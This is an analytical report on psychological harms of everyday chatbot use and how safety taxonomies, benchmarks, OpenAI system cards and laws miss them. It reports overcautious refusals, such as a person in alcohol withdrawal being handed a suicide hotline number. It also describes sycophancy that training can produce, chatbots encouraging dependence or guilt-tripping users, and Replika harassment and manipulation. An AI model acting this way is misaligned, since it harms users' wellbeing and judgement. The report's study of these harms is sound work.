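# Psychological harms of everyday AI use: finding what safety taxonomies leave out and adding it soundly

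## Psychological harm and what a harm taxonomy does

A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of defined kinds of harm. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use these lists to decide what to test before they release a system. Researchers and public bodies use them to sort reports of things that went wrong, and legislators draw on them when they write rules. Most of the lists were developed around dangerous content and malicious requests, such as instructions for a weapon or help with a fraud, and they tended to give psychological harm only a line or two. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) object in *From Lived Experience to Insight* that earlier taxonomies under-represent psychological harm by treating it as a sub-category of broader AI risks.

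The omission matters more as chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer in ordinary language, become part of daily life. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening for a year has made no malicious request and may never receive a dangerous reply, so a test for dangerous replies cannot show whether the habit harmed them.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Use falls steeply with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. Most use is mundane. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs use them for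 tasks at work. A fifth of adults ask chatbots for medical advice, and only 4% use them for companionship.

Teenagers use chatbots more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them, based on a Pew survey in autumn 2025. More than half had used them to look for information or get help with schoolwork, and 16% for casual conversation. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children by the US online-safety group Common Sense Media, found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot.

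The number of people who turn to chatbots with their feelings is harder to estimate. The Washington Times (2026) reported a survey by the research organisation RAND on young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has figures from more than 5,500 students at 21 schools and school districts, all in the foundation's own programmes.

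| Source | Who, and when | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice from chatbots | 12% |
| The Washington Times, on RAND | Ages 12 to 21, November 2025 | Asking chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
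| Common Sense Media | Ages 9 to 17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all children |
| The Jed Foundation | Students, October 2025 to April 2026 | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

Age and sampling explain some of this spread, but question wording probably explains more. Pew's 12% and Common Sense Media's 32% come from surveys of overlapping age groups about half a year apart. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may well say yes to "personal problems" and no to "emotional support". The direction of change is clearer than the level, since a similar RAND survey a year earlier found 13.1%.

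None of these figures measures harm. The Jed Foundation found that students who use AI when in distress more often report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. But Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, cautions in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the survey, told NPR that early data from other researchers point to an effect in both directions.

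### What counts as psychological harm

Psychological harm is a lasting or significant setback to a person's mental health, beliefs, judgement, agency or relationships. (Agency is the capacity to make one's own decisions and act on them.) Some published definitions are wider. Chandra and colleagues include "any negative impact on an individual's mental or emotional well-being". By that definition, a student is harmed if she feels stung when a chatbot criticises her essay, even though the experience may do her good. A taxonomy that counted every such moment would fill up with trivial cases, and the safest chatbot by its measure would be one that never criticised anybody. Requiring a lasting or significant setback avoids this, but reviewers have to judge where "significant" begins, and even careful ones will sometimes disagree.

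Harm also differs from a diagnosed disorder. Harm is a change for the worse that something caused, whereas a diagnosis identifies a condition, usually without settling its cause. A woman may break with her family on a chatbot's bad advice without meeting the criteria for any disorder. A man who had depression for ten years before he first opened a chatbot may not have been harmed by using it. The popular phrase "AI psychosis" blurs this distinction. Mental health experts in The Washington Post's *Disturbing rise of AI psychosis* call it an informal label rather than a clinical diagnosis, and one of them, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, said in 2025 that the evidence so far was largely anecdotal.

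A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. AI testers often use the word for a category of bad output, as in the twelve hazards of AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a function of how great the harm would be and how likely it is, and Chandra and colleagues build on that definition. A low probability of harm can still matter when many people are exposed. RAND estimates that roughly 8.2 million young Americans ask chatbots for mental health advice. At a hypothetical rate of one in a thousand, 8,200 of them would come to serious harm.

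A risk factor is an observable behaviour or circumstance that makes harm more likely but does not show that harm occurred. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, bases a monitoring method on risk factors. The method uses eight chatbot behaviours that a detector can find in a single reply, such as asking the user to stay because the chatbot needs the company, or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. Such a remark may be harmless once but is more worrying if repeated every night for a month. Even then, it may be impossible to tell from the conversation log whether the user was harmed.

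Akpinar and colleagues also separate the choice of which behaviours to watch, which is partly a value judgement, from the technical task of detecting them. A detector could be excellent at finding a behaviour that turns out not to matter. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, found little evidence of population-level causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional harm, although it did find a growing body of correlations. The claim that these features make harm more likely is therefore still a reasoned expectation for many supposed risk factors.

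### Behaviour, impact and context

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to stop snacking at night, and it tells them both to show some discipline and skip breakfast whenever they slip. The first is annoyed and closes the window. The second, who is recovering from an eating disorder, skips breakfast, then lunch, and relapses within a few weeks.

In both conversations, the AI behaviour is blunt advice to eat less. The impact on the person is irritation in one case and a relapse in the other. The context is what links the behaviour to the impact, here the second user's medical history. Chandra and colleagues drew this three-part split from a survey of people with experience of mental health problems. They describe a similar composite case in which advice to "regain discipline" worsened a user's struggles with body image. They also found that different behaviours can have the same impact, as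 when a chatbot's refusal to help one user and its pressure on another both led to a feeling of lost individuality.

A taxonomy that mixes the three parts can count the same case more than once. Suppose its headings are "flattery", "delusion" and "users under 18". If a chatbot flatters a fifteen-year-old until he believes he has special powers, his case belongs under every heading, so the yearly total counts him three times. Keeping the parts separate also shows who can observe each one. A developer can observe the chatbot's behaviour and change it. The impact is more often visible to the user, a relative or a doctor, and the context may be visible only to the user.

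The split does not settle what the chatbot should have done. Treating every question about snacking as a possible sign of an eating disorder would make it tiresome and of little use to most people who ask, but never considering the possibility would harm some users. A taxonomy can at least record the behaviour and the vulnerable context as a pair, so that testers know to try the same question with and without a hint of the user's history.

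### What a missing category costs

Test teams work from a list of harm categories. For each one they write prompts, collect the chatbot's replies and score them, so a harm without a category gets no prompts and no score. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to sound warmer and, as a side effect, it begins urging lonely users not to log off. Its scores on weapons, fraud and hate speech don't change, and the release goes ahead. Testing can also miss a harm that has a category, if the team asks only one question and the behaviour doesn't appear until around the fortieth message.

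In incident records, a report without its own category ends up under "other" or the nearest broad heading, such as self-harm, where nobody can later find or count it. JCOTS found a lack of independent incident reporting for commercial chatbots. Its figure of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use in a year comes from New York Times reporters. Cases gathered by journalists can show that such crises happen, but not how often.

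Better categories would not solve all of this, because everyday use is often private. Jonathan Cantor, a co-author of the RAND study, says in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) that many young people appear to seek mental health advice from chatbots without their parents or clinicians knowing. In a Common Sense Media survey, 53% of children who had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was wrong for their age had not told a trusted adult.

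When the taxonomy behind a law leaves out a harm, the law does not cover it. Legislators in more than 30 US states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, by JCOTS's count, and 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. Many of the bills apply to "companion chatbots", products marketed for emotional or social use. The commission concluded that this distinction is not meaningful for policy purposes, since any chatbot that can hold an emotional conversation carries the same risks. Pew's figures support that view: 44% of adults use ChatGPT, while about a tenth or fewer use Character.ai, which is known for its companions. A law limited to companion products would not protect people who talk to ChatGPT about their troubles.

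Vaguely defined categories also cause harm. If a statute penalised "emotional dependence" without defining it, a cautious company might end any conversation in which a user mentioned feeling low.

### Sycophancy, and how training can produce it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. For example, if a man writes that he will leave his job and put his savings into a phone app, a chatbot might call the plan bold and offer to design a logo, and every line of that reply would pass a test for dangerous content.

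Such a habit can come out of training without anyone intending it. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then shape its conduct with human feedback: people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

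P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose that 55% of the time, people choosing between two equally good replies pick the one that agrees with them. The reward model fits this preference by giving agreement a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The last stage of training then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. The bonus is small but nearly always available, so a mild preference among people can become a consistent pattern in the model's replies. The problem gets worse where the people comparing replies cannot check the facts, because pleasing errors then go unpenalized. Developers can counteract this, for instance by paying experts to grade replies for accuracy, and how much a given chatbot flatters depends on the balance between these pressures.

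Some clinicians suspect a commercial motive. A psychologist in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* argues that companies design their models to keep users on the platform, which makes the models sycophantic. She may be right about some products, but this is her opinion about motives, and the mechanism above can produce sycophancy from sincere approval alone. Banning engagement targets would therefore not remove sycophancy by itself, and high user ratings are poor evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

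In the three-part split, sycophancy is a behaviour, and its impact depends on the situation. Praising a bad poem may have no impact worth recording, but agreeing with a person who is losing touch with reality may harm them. *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025) describes a simulation study in which all the models could, to varying extents, fail to challenge delusional content.

### The steps in extending a taxonomy

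To add to a taxonomy, reviewers first check which harms existing lists cover. A harm may be missing entirely, hidden in a broad category, named but not tested for, or counted only when the user has bad intent. Reviewers then search for candidate harms in users' own accounts, conversation logs and complaints.

A candidate harm is only suspected, so reviewers need to grade the evidence for it before anyone debates priorities. They must keep that grade separate from severity, because a terrible harm may have weaker evidence than a mild one, such as three anecdotes rather than a large trial. Reviewers then examine how each harm comes about, who is exposed, and how common the condition already was among people who do not use AI.

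Ranking the harms comes after that. Testers need a ranking because their time is limited, but one made earlier would mostly reflect which cases had reached the newspapers. The last step is to write the definitions and test them. Two people working independently should file the same conversation under the same heading. If they often don't, the definition needs rewriting before anyone uses it to score a chatbot or draft a law.

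## Checking what current taxonomies cover

A coverage check compares a list of suspected harms with the taxonomies already in use. The resulting grid, with harms as rows and taxonomies as columns, shows where a new category would add something. Reviewers who skip this step may spend months defining a harm that an existing taxonomy already defines well. They may also assume that tests exist for a harm because a taxonomy has a heading that seems to cover it.

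### How to fill in the grid

Every row needs a full description of the harm, because a bare label such as "manipulation" fits too many things. Reviewers then look for that harm in each taxonomy's own definitions. If the taxonomy defines the harm and has tests for it, they mark the cell "tested". Otherwise they usually find one of four kinds of gap:

- Absent: no definition in the taxonomy includes the harm.
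- Buried: the harm falls inside a broader category, so nobody can see how a chatbot scores on it or how often it occurs.
- Named but untested: the taxonomy mentions the harm, but no test looks for it.
- Bad intent only: the taxonomy counts the harm only when a user sets out to hurt someone.

Searching a taxonomy for keywords is a poor substitute for reading its definitions. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the twelve hazards of the AILuminate benchmark, and the definitions include the phrase "psychological abuse". The phrase is listed under nonviolent crimes, next to threats and labour trafficking, and a chatbot fails in this category if it helps or encourages a user to commit the crime. A chatbot that makes its user feel guilty for logging off neither commits a crime nor helps with one, so manipulation by the product should be marked "bad intent only".

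Each column in the grid needs a date because taxonomies change. An audit of OpenAI would have found no standard test for emotional reliance in September 2025 but one a month later. It also helps if two people fill in the grid separately and note the passage that supports each mark.

### A grid for eight candidate harms

The grid below covers three lists with different purposes. The first is AILuminate, a public benchmark run by the industry nonprofit MLCommons. The second comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), in which the company describes the model's safety tests and their results. The third is KORA, Korabench's taxonomy of risks to children. The KORA column records only definitions, so "own category" there doesn't show whether a harm is tested.

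| Candidate harm | AILuminate, from Ghosh and colleagues | GPT-5.5 Instant, from OpenAI | KORA, from Korabench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Tested, one reply at a time | Tested over long conversations | Own category |
| Emotional overreliance | Absent | Tested (named but untested before October 2025) | Own category: parasocial attachment |
| Delusions that the chatbot strengthens | Absent | Tested, under mental health | Buried in sycophancy |
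| Bad decisions after flattering advice | Buried in specialised advice | Absent | Own category: sycophancy |
| Manipulation by the chatbot | Bad intent only | Buried in emotional reliance | Own category: emotional grooming and manipulation |
| Withdrawal from friends and family | Absent | Buried in emotional reliance | Buried in emotional grooming and manipulation |
| Weakened judgement or skills | Absent | Absent | Own category: cognitive atrophy and dependency |
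| Distress from a refusal or a withdrawn model | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. KORA defines sycophancy as agreeableness that reinforces a child's misconceptions, cognitive errors or unsafe impulses. That could include delusions, but a reviewer who required the word "delusion" would mark them "absent". The OpenAI column covers one system card, and the company may test for things that the card leaves out.

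The rows are also only candidates. A row of empty cells shows that none of these taxonomies covers the harm, but it is not evidence that the harm is common or even real.

Three columns cannot represent the whole field. A full audit would also cover the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the MIT AI Risk Repository, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the policies and system cards of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each would have to be read directly, because these documents cannot be assumed to have the gaps found above.

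### Why the gaps arise

AILuminate has the emptiest column because each of its tests consists of one prompt and one reply. A panel of language models then marks the reply as acceptable or not. MLCommons prepared 1,000 prompts per hazard for each of two test sets, 24,000 in all. At that scale, short exchanges are cheap to run and fairly easy to judge consistently. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not address hazards that emerge through extended dialogue or the cumulative effects of repeated interactions. Hazards that need a longer context are still listed as out of scope on the benchmark's MLCommons page.

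Testing a single exchange also favours harms that are visible in the content of a reply. The panel can judge whether a reply contains instructions for a bomb, but not how a hundred friendly replies have changed the way someone spends their evenings. Ghosh and colleagues state that their taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 144 open safety datasets, the vast majority of which also deal with content, whether dangerous, toxic, biased or invasive of privacy.

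AILuminate's prompts represent "malicious or vulnerable users", so the common criticism that safety tests assume a malicious user is half right in its case. Some of these users ask outright, while others offer a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. But all of them ask for something hazardous, unlike a lonely person who wants help declining a party invitation.

The thresholds come largely from criminal law and physical injury. AILuminate's physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass harm, and suicide and self-harm. Its overview describes the nonphysical group as risks that may cause "psychological, social, or economic damage", yet the five categories in that group are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. None covers psychological harm that a chatbot does to its user. The self-harm category includes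 disordered eating, but only where the harm is intentional. A reply may endorse smoking or extreme sports, because people don't do these things in order to injure themselves. The same condition would exclude harms such as losing touch with friends, which people don't intend either.

MLCommons had a good reason for these thresholds. It wanted a minimum standard that companies in every country could accept, and it is easier to get agreement on harms from bombs than on harms such as loneliness.

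The specialised advice category shows how a taxonomy can miss a harm that falls under one of its broad headings. It covers medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, and a reply passes if it includes a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to look only for advice and a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". If the man who wants to put his savings into a phone app consults a chatbot, a reply that calls the plan brilliant and adds "consult a financial adviser" passes, while sober, accurate advice with no disclaimer fails.

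AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", means that fewer than 0.1% of replies broke the rules in the benchmark's twelve categories. A buyer would be mistaken to read it as a general certificate of safety, though that doesn't make AILuminate a bad benchmark for what it measures.

### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk fourteen months before announcing a standard test for it. AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) recounts that the company, while testing a version of GPT-4o that speaks aloud, saw users form what looked like emotional relationships with the model and warned of "emotional reliance" in a report. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies would join suicide and self-harm in the baseline tests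 for future models.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, cites legal filings that describe the original testing of GPT-5 as badly inadequate. That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but OpenAI's account supports a narrower version of it, that neither of the two new tests existed when the company released the August 2025 version of the model.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The emotional reliance test checks for replies that break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Gradually worsening depression, without talk of self-harm, fits neither definition well.

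The August version gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental health cases. After an update on 3 October, the figures were 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its models were handling poorly at the time, so the first scores were bound to be low and don't measure how often ChatGPT replied badly to people in crisis overall. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret because OpenAI wrote the policies, built the tests and used language models to grade the answers. JCOTS counts the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing among the main obstacles to learning how risky chatbots are.

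OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the test cases as typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain undesirable replies from older models. The new model has to recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong. This is much closer to everyday use than the isolated exchanges that safety testing is often criticized for relying on, although the grader judged only the last reply.

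By May 2026, OpenAI had replaced the fixed scripts with simulated users that react to the chatbot, and it graded every chatbot message. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 for emotional reliance, 0.999 for mental health and 0.913 for self-harm. About one message in 27 therefore broke the emotional reliance policy, and about one in 11 broke the self-harm policy, in conversations with simulated users designed to provoke failures. GPT-5.5 Instant's predecessor had scored 0.995 for emotional reliance. OpenAI found that the drop was not statistically significant and saw no rise in bad replies when it tried the model on live users, but it said it would investigate why the simulated and live results differed.

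Results from prepared tests and live use had differed before. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the prepared emotional reliance cases but better in early measurements of live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live-use gain. So "tested" in the grid means only that a test exists. These documents don't establish whether a better score means fewer people are harmed.

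The latest of these cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), goes further in some respects. It records improvements over the previous model in all three areas and sets stricter limits for users the company believes are under 18. The model should avoid romantic roleplay with them and should not present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. With users of any age, it should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships.

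Whether a reply passes then depends on what the policy counts as encouragement. The technology newsletter Platformer examined a ChatGPT reply that included the line "you deserve connection with others too" and ended with a question about what made conversations with ChatGPT feel easier or better than talking to people. Platformer's writer thought this was an odd way to reduce someone's dependence. A grader could reasonably pass the reply for its advice or fail it for its closing question, and the score alone would not show which rule the grader followed.

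### Three months of acceptable replies

An invented case shows what taxonomies can still miss. Daniel is 27, lives alone and has four close friends he sees at a weekly quiz. In March he starts using a chatbot to plan his meals. In April, worn out after a bad week at work, he asks it for a kind way to skip the quiz, and it writes a warm, tactful message. Two weeks later, one of the friends teases him about his job. The chatbot tells him that his hurt makes sense and suggests he mention it to the friend, but he doesn't.

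By May, Daniel talks to the AI most evenings. He writes that it is easier than people, and it answers that it is glad to help and hopes he has others to talk to as well. Over the following weeks it drafts ten more polite excuses for him. By mid-June his friends have stopped asking, and he has not seen any of them for five weeks.

AILuminate's rules find nothing to object to, because no reply touches any of the twelve hazards. OpenAI's rule against encouraging exclusive relationships is also intact, and one reply even pointed Daniel towards other people. If the chatbot sent him 400 messages, each one earns a mark of 1, and the score is the average:

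S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₀₀) / 400 = 1.000

This kind of average ignores the order of the messages and who received them. The same 400 messages would score 1.000 if the chatbot had sent one each to 400 different people, and they would then have done no harm. The eleven excuses are worrying because the chatbot sent them all to the same man.

A reviewer can't tell from the log whether the chatbot harmed Daniel. He may have been getting depressed and would have withdrawn anyway, or his friends may have been unkind and he is better off without them. A careful reviewer would therefore record a risk factor, which is that the chatbot repeatedly helped him avoid people and never mentioned the pattern. Daniel or someone who knows him would need to confirm the impact, his lost contact with friends.

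A multi-turn test could script a user like Daniel across thirty separate conversations and check whether the chatbot ever brings up the cancelled evenings. The chatbot would need access to earlier conversations, and some of the groundwork exists. OpenAI describes a safeguard called "safety context" that combines warning signs across conversations, and it tested GPT-6 Astra with this safeguard on difficult cases of self-harm and violence. If the safeguard were extended to loneliness, plenty of people who enjoy a quiet month at home would resent a chatbot that tracked how often they stayed in.

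### Two lists that already include psychological harms

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already extends an existing taxonomy. It uses reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Its developers started with ten categories based on a scheme by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and added three: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the incident's severity in every category on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

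The new headings make it possible to count these cases. But emotional overreliance, a delusional spiral and the loss of friends could all be counted as "psychological harm", and no one could tell from a rising total which of them was becoming more common. The lowest level, "negligible", also needs careful interpretation because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

The tracker rates individual incidents, and MIT warns that it therefore misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. Daniel's three months could in principle be entered as one incident, but someone would have to volunteer a report to the database. People will probably report a suicide that leads to a lawsuit, but they almost certainly won't report that a man has stopped going to the quiz.

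KORA is far more detailed, with 25 categories in eight groups. It has separate entries for sycophancy, parasocial attachment, and emotional manipulation. It describes parasocial attachment as fostering dependency by posing as a sentient friend or partner, and its entry on emotional manipulation includes using guilt to keep a child engaged. Another entry, on cognitive atrophy and dependency, covers chatbots that discourage a child from effortful thinking by solving problems too readily.

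That last definition shows how hard these categories are to write. Feeling discouraged is an impact on the child, but a tester who reads the chatbot's reply sees only the chatbot's behaviour. One tester might fail any chatbot that answers a homework question directly, while another might pass it because nothing in the transcript shows discouragement. KORA's definitions of "developmental inappropriateness" and "cognitive mismatch" also share almost the same first sentence, about replies that are misaligned with the child's age, so a single bad reply could count under both.

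Its definitions would need rewriting before anyone used them for adults. An adult who asks a chatbot to write a routine letter has usually decided, perhaps rightly, that the letter isn't worth the effort.

### Laws as lists of harms

Laws name some of these harms more directly than industry benchmarks do. Among the laws that Ifländer and colleagues review, China's 2026 Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services go furthest. They report that Article 8 prohibits several activities and that Article 10 calls for "emotional boundaries" and for the prevention of "overdependence" and the "replacement of social interaction". The last phrase describes the harm in Daniel's case, and none of the three lists in the grid has a separate category for it.

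The measures apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, while California's SB 243 and a similar New York law apply to companion chatbots. Daniel's chatbot is general-purpose, so none of these rules clearly covers it. The EU's AI Act covers many more systems and bans certain manipulative techniques, but it explicitly mentions emotions only in its rules on software that infers them from biometric data.

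JCOTS found that this year's American chatbot laws focus overwhelmingly on emotional and relational risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and that ten of them contain specific provisions for minors. JCOTS itself defines emotional and relational harms without setting a threshold of severity. It partly avoids this problem by recommending that legislators regulate design features instead of content, because an inspector can check whether a product has a feature without proving that it hurt anyone.

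Many of these laws call for a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that this does much, because correcting a fact rarely changes a feeling. They cite research in which some users still believed a chatbot was human after being told it wasn't. Most people who become attached to a chatbot presumably know it is a machine, so they would learn nothing new from the notice. It may still help a child or a confused user.

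### Do frameworks cover emotional harm "narrowly or not at all"?

Ifländer and colleagues make the broadest criticism of existing taxonomies. They propose the term "affective safety" for the risks that exist because humans are emotional, and argue that current frameworks address these risks narrowly or not at all. They cite early risk taxonomies (including one that Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021), content-heavy datasets, and the first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, which they say treats emotional harm as peripheral. The laws that address emotional harm seriously apply mainly to companion products.

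AILuminate almost completely supports the claim that current taxonomies cover these harms "narrowly" or "not at all", but OpenAI's tests do not. Those tests apply to a general-purpose chatbot, use long conversations, and have been part of OpenAI's baseline since October 2025. The survey in *Affective AI Safety* does not discuss them. KORA also weakens the claim because it has separate categories for five of the eight harms in the grid, though only for children. It is still fair to say that much of the field covers these harms narrowly in 2026, but "not at all" was more accurate in 2024.

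Ifländer and colleagues do identify a kind of harm that every column of the grid leaves out, which they call third-party harm. It affects people who never used the chatbot, such as Daniel's friends, who lost him too. It would make a reasonable ninth row.

Other parts of Ifländer and colleagues' framework are harder to use. They define affective harm as a setback to someone's emotional life "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual", and one of their main types is affective self-alienation, which they describe as hard for the affected person to detect. People do sometimes fail to notice harm, but if contentment can itself be a symptom, no user's testimony could ever count against the diagnosis. A taxonomy built on that definition could label millions of satisfied people as victims. Ifländer and colleagues accept that users' reports at the time are not enough to establish the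 truth, and they call for measures of dependency and lost autonomy. Until someone develops these measures, such categories can serve only as hypotheses.

They also conclude that extending existing frameworks cannot solve the problem, because the harms are cumulative and the frameworks judge single outputs. Extending their existing lists has let OpenAI and the developers of MIT's tracker identify cases they previously missed. But OpenAI still scores one message at a time, and the tracker still rates one incident at a time. Daniel's chatbot would have received full marks in a new category for social withdrawal if it were scored the same way.

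## Finding harms that have no category

A coverage check can only find harms that somebody has already thought of. To find others, reviewers need evidence of what happens to people who use chatbots, and every source of that evidence leaves some people out. Daniel, the invented user whose chatbot wrote eleven excuses to his friends, would be easy to miss. He wouldn't answer a survey about bad experiences with AI, because he doesn't think he has had one, and he has no reason to post on a forum or see a doctor. A friend might notice the change in him, or an analyst who could read all his conversations together.

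| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of people with a bad experience | Impacts and personal circumstances, in users' own words | Harms that users don't notice or don't blame on AI | At the start, when nobody knows the categories |
| Public forum posts | Complaints that nobody prompted, in large numbers | People who don't post | To spot new harms quickly |
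| Review of publications | Harms described somewhere but missing from taxonomies | Anything nobody has written about | For a cheap first list |
| Incident databases | Severe cases, with dates and named products | Slow, mild or private harms | To check that the list covers the worst known cases |
| Simulated users | Chatbot behaviour in situations too dangerous to try on people | Any effect on a person | To look for variants of a known failure |
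| Reports from relatives and friends | Changes that the user cannot see | The user's own view, and people with nobody close | For harms that impair self-awareness |
| Donated chat logs | Whole conversations, including the dull ones | Rare behaviours, and people who won't donate | To trace how a harm develops |
| Provider's logs | Rare behaviours, and patterns across many users | Life outside the chat | To search for something uncommon |
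| Clinical records | Diagnoses, dates and medical history | People who never seek care | To check serious harms against earlier illness |

### Asking people what went wrong

Chandra and colleagues derived their split between behaviour, impact and context from a survey they ran between July and September 2024. They recruited 283 people, nearly all through UserTesting, a platform that pays people for their opinions of products. Participants had to have lived experience of mental health problems and to have suffered a negative psychological impact from using a chatbot.

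For up to three incidents, participants described in their own words the situation, what the chatbot did, how it affected them and for how long. They saw lists of behaviours and impacts to choose from only after giving these descriptions. After discarding seven unusable accounts, the researchers had 290 from 279 people. Two researchers labelled about a quarter of the accounts without a fixed scheme, and four then refined the categories by merging some and splitting others.

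They took the draft to seven experts by experience, members of an advisory board who represent people with mental health problems. In the first of three one-hour workshops, the seven looked at a list of harms from published taxonomies and said what was missing. In the second, they chose the pairs of behaviour and impact that worried them most. In the third, they marked up a branching story about Alex, a man who asks a chatbot for help with anxiety, to show what the chatbot should never do and what it or Alex could do differently.

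The final taxonomy has 19 AI behaviours, 21 impacts and 15 contexts. The behaviours include several that tests for dangerous content would not flag, such as emotional insensitivity, relentless positivity and "denial of service", meaning a refusal to help. One participant going through alcohol withdrawal asked for support and got the number of a suicide hotline. The cautious reply left the participant feeling alienated and foolish. None of the three taxonomies in the coverage grid covers distress from refusals.

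Nine of the 21 impacts closely match options that the survey offered, including over-reliance, loss of agency and friction in relationships, so not every category was a discovery. Participants wrote their accounts before they saw those options, but three of the four researchers who analysed the answers had designed the survey and already knew them. Better evidence of discovery comes from the categories that were not among the options, such as regret over using the technology, existential crisis and reminders of past trauma.

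The survey cannot show how common any of these harms are, because everyone in it had to have had a bad experience. For harms that users recognise, the share of all users affected is

P(harm) = P(bad experience) × P(harm, given a bad experience).

The survey provides information only about the last term. Suppose one participant in ten describes a particular harm. If 2% of chatbot users have ever had a bad experience, the harm affects 0.2% of users, but if 30% have, it affects 3%. Even the last term may differ for other people, since all the participants had experience of mental health problems and about three-quarters were 35 or younger. The researchers asked participants how often the same thing happens to the general population, but they could only guess.

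Many of the incidents were also minor. Participants rated 141 of the 290 as having little or no noticeable effect on their daily lives, and in 139 the effect lasted a few days at most. Reviewers who require a lasting or significant setback would have to exclude many of them. In 83% of the scenarios participants felt the impact immediately. This is unsurprising, because the survey question was about the last time a chatbot affected them badly, and a gradual harm, such as a friendship fading over three months, has no single occasion to recall.

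Workshops can also bring in professionals. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* describes one where researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts discussed how to define and categorise chatbot harms. Such a group may predict harms before any user reports them, but some of those harms may never happen, so its suggestions need evidence from users.

### Reading what users post

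Forum posts are useful because people write them unprompted and some include the conversation itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied r/replika, a Reddit forum for users of the companion app Replika. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, and extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots shared by 10,149 users. Each excerpt came with a post, which often showed how the user had reacted.

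Their first list of codes came from existing taxonomies and consisted mostly of outcomes, such as emotional harm and financial loss. When two researchers tried it on 400 excerpts, they often disagreed, and the list had no place for things like manipulation or sexual harassment by the chatbot. They rebuilt it around what the chatbot does, with help from research on how people mistreat each other in relationships. The new list has 13 behaviours in six categories:

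- Harassment and violence: 34.3% of the harmful cases
- Relational transgression: 25.9%
- Misinformation and disinformation: 18.7%
- Verbal abuse and hate: 9.4%
- Substance abuse and self-harm: 7.4%
- Privacy violations: 4.1%

Relational transgression means breaking the rules that people expect a friend or partner to follow. It covers disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. In one case of disregard, a user said that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and asked about going back to work. The user was furious, but a conventional safety test would not flag the reply.

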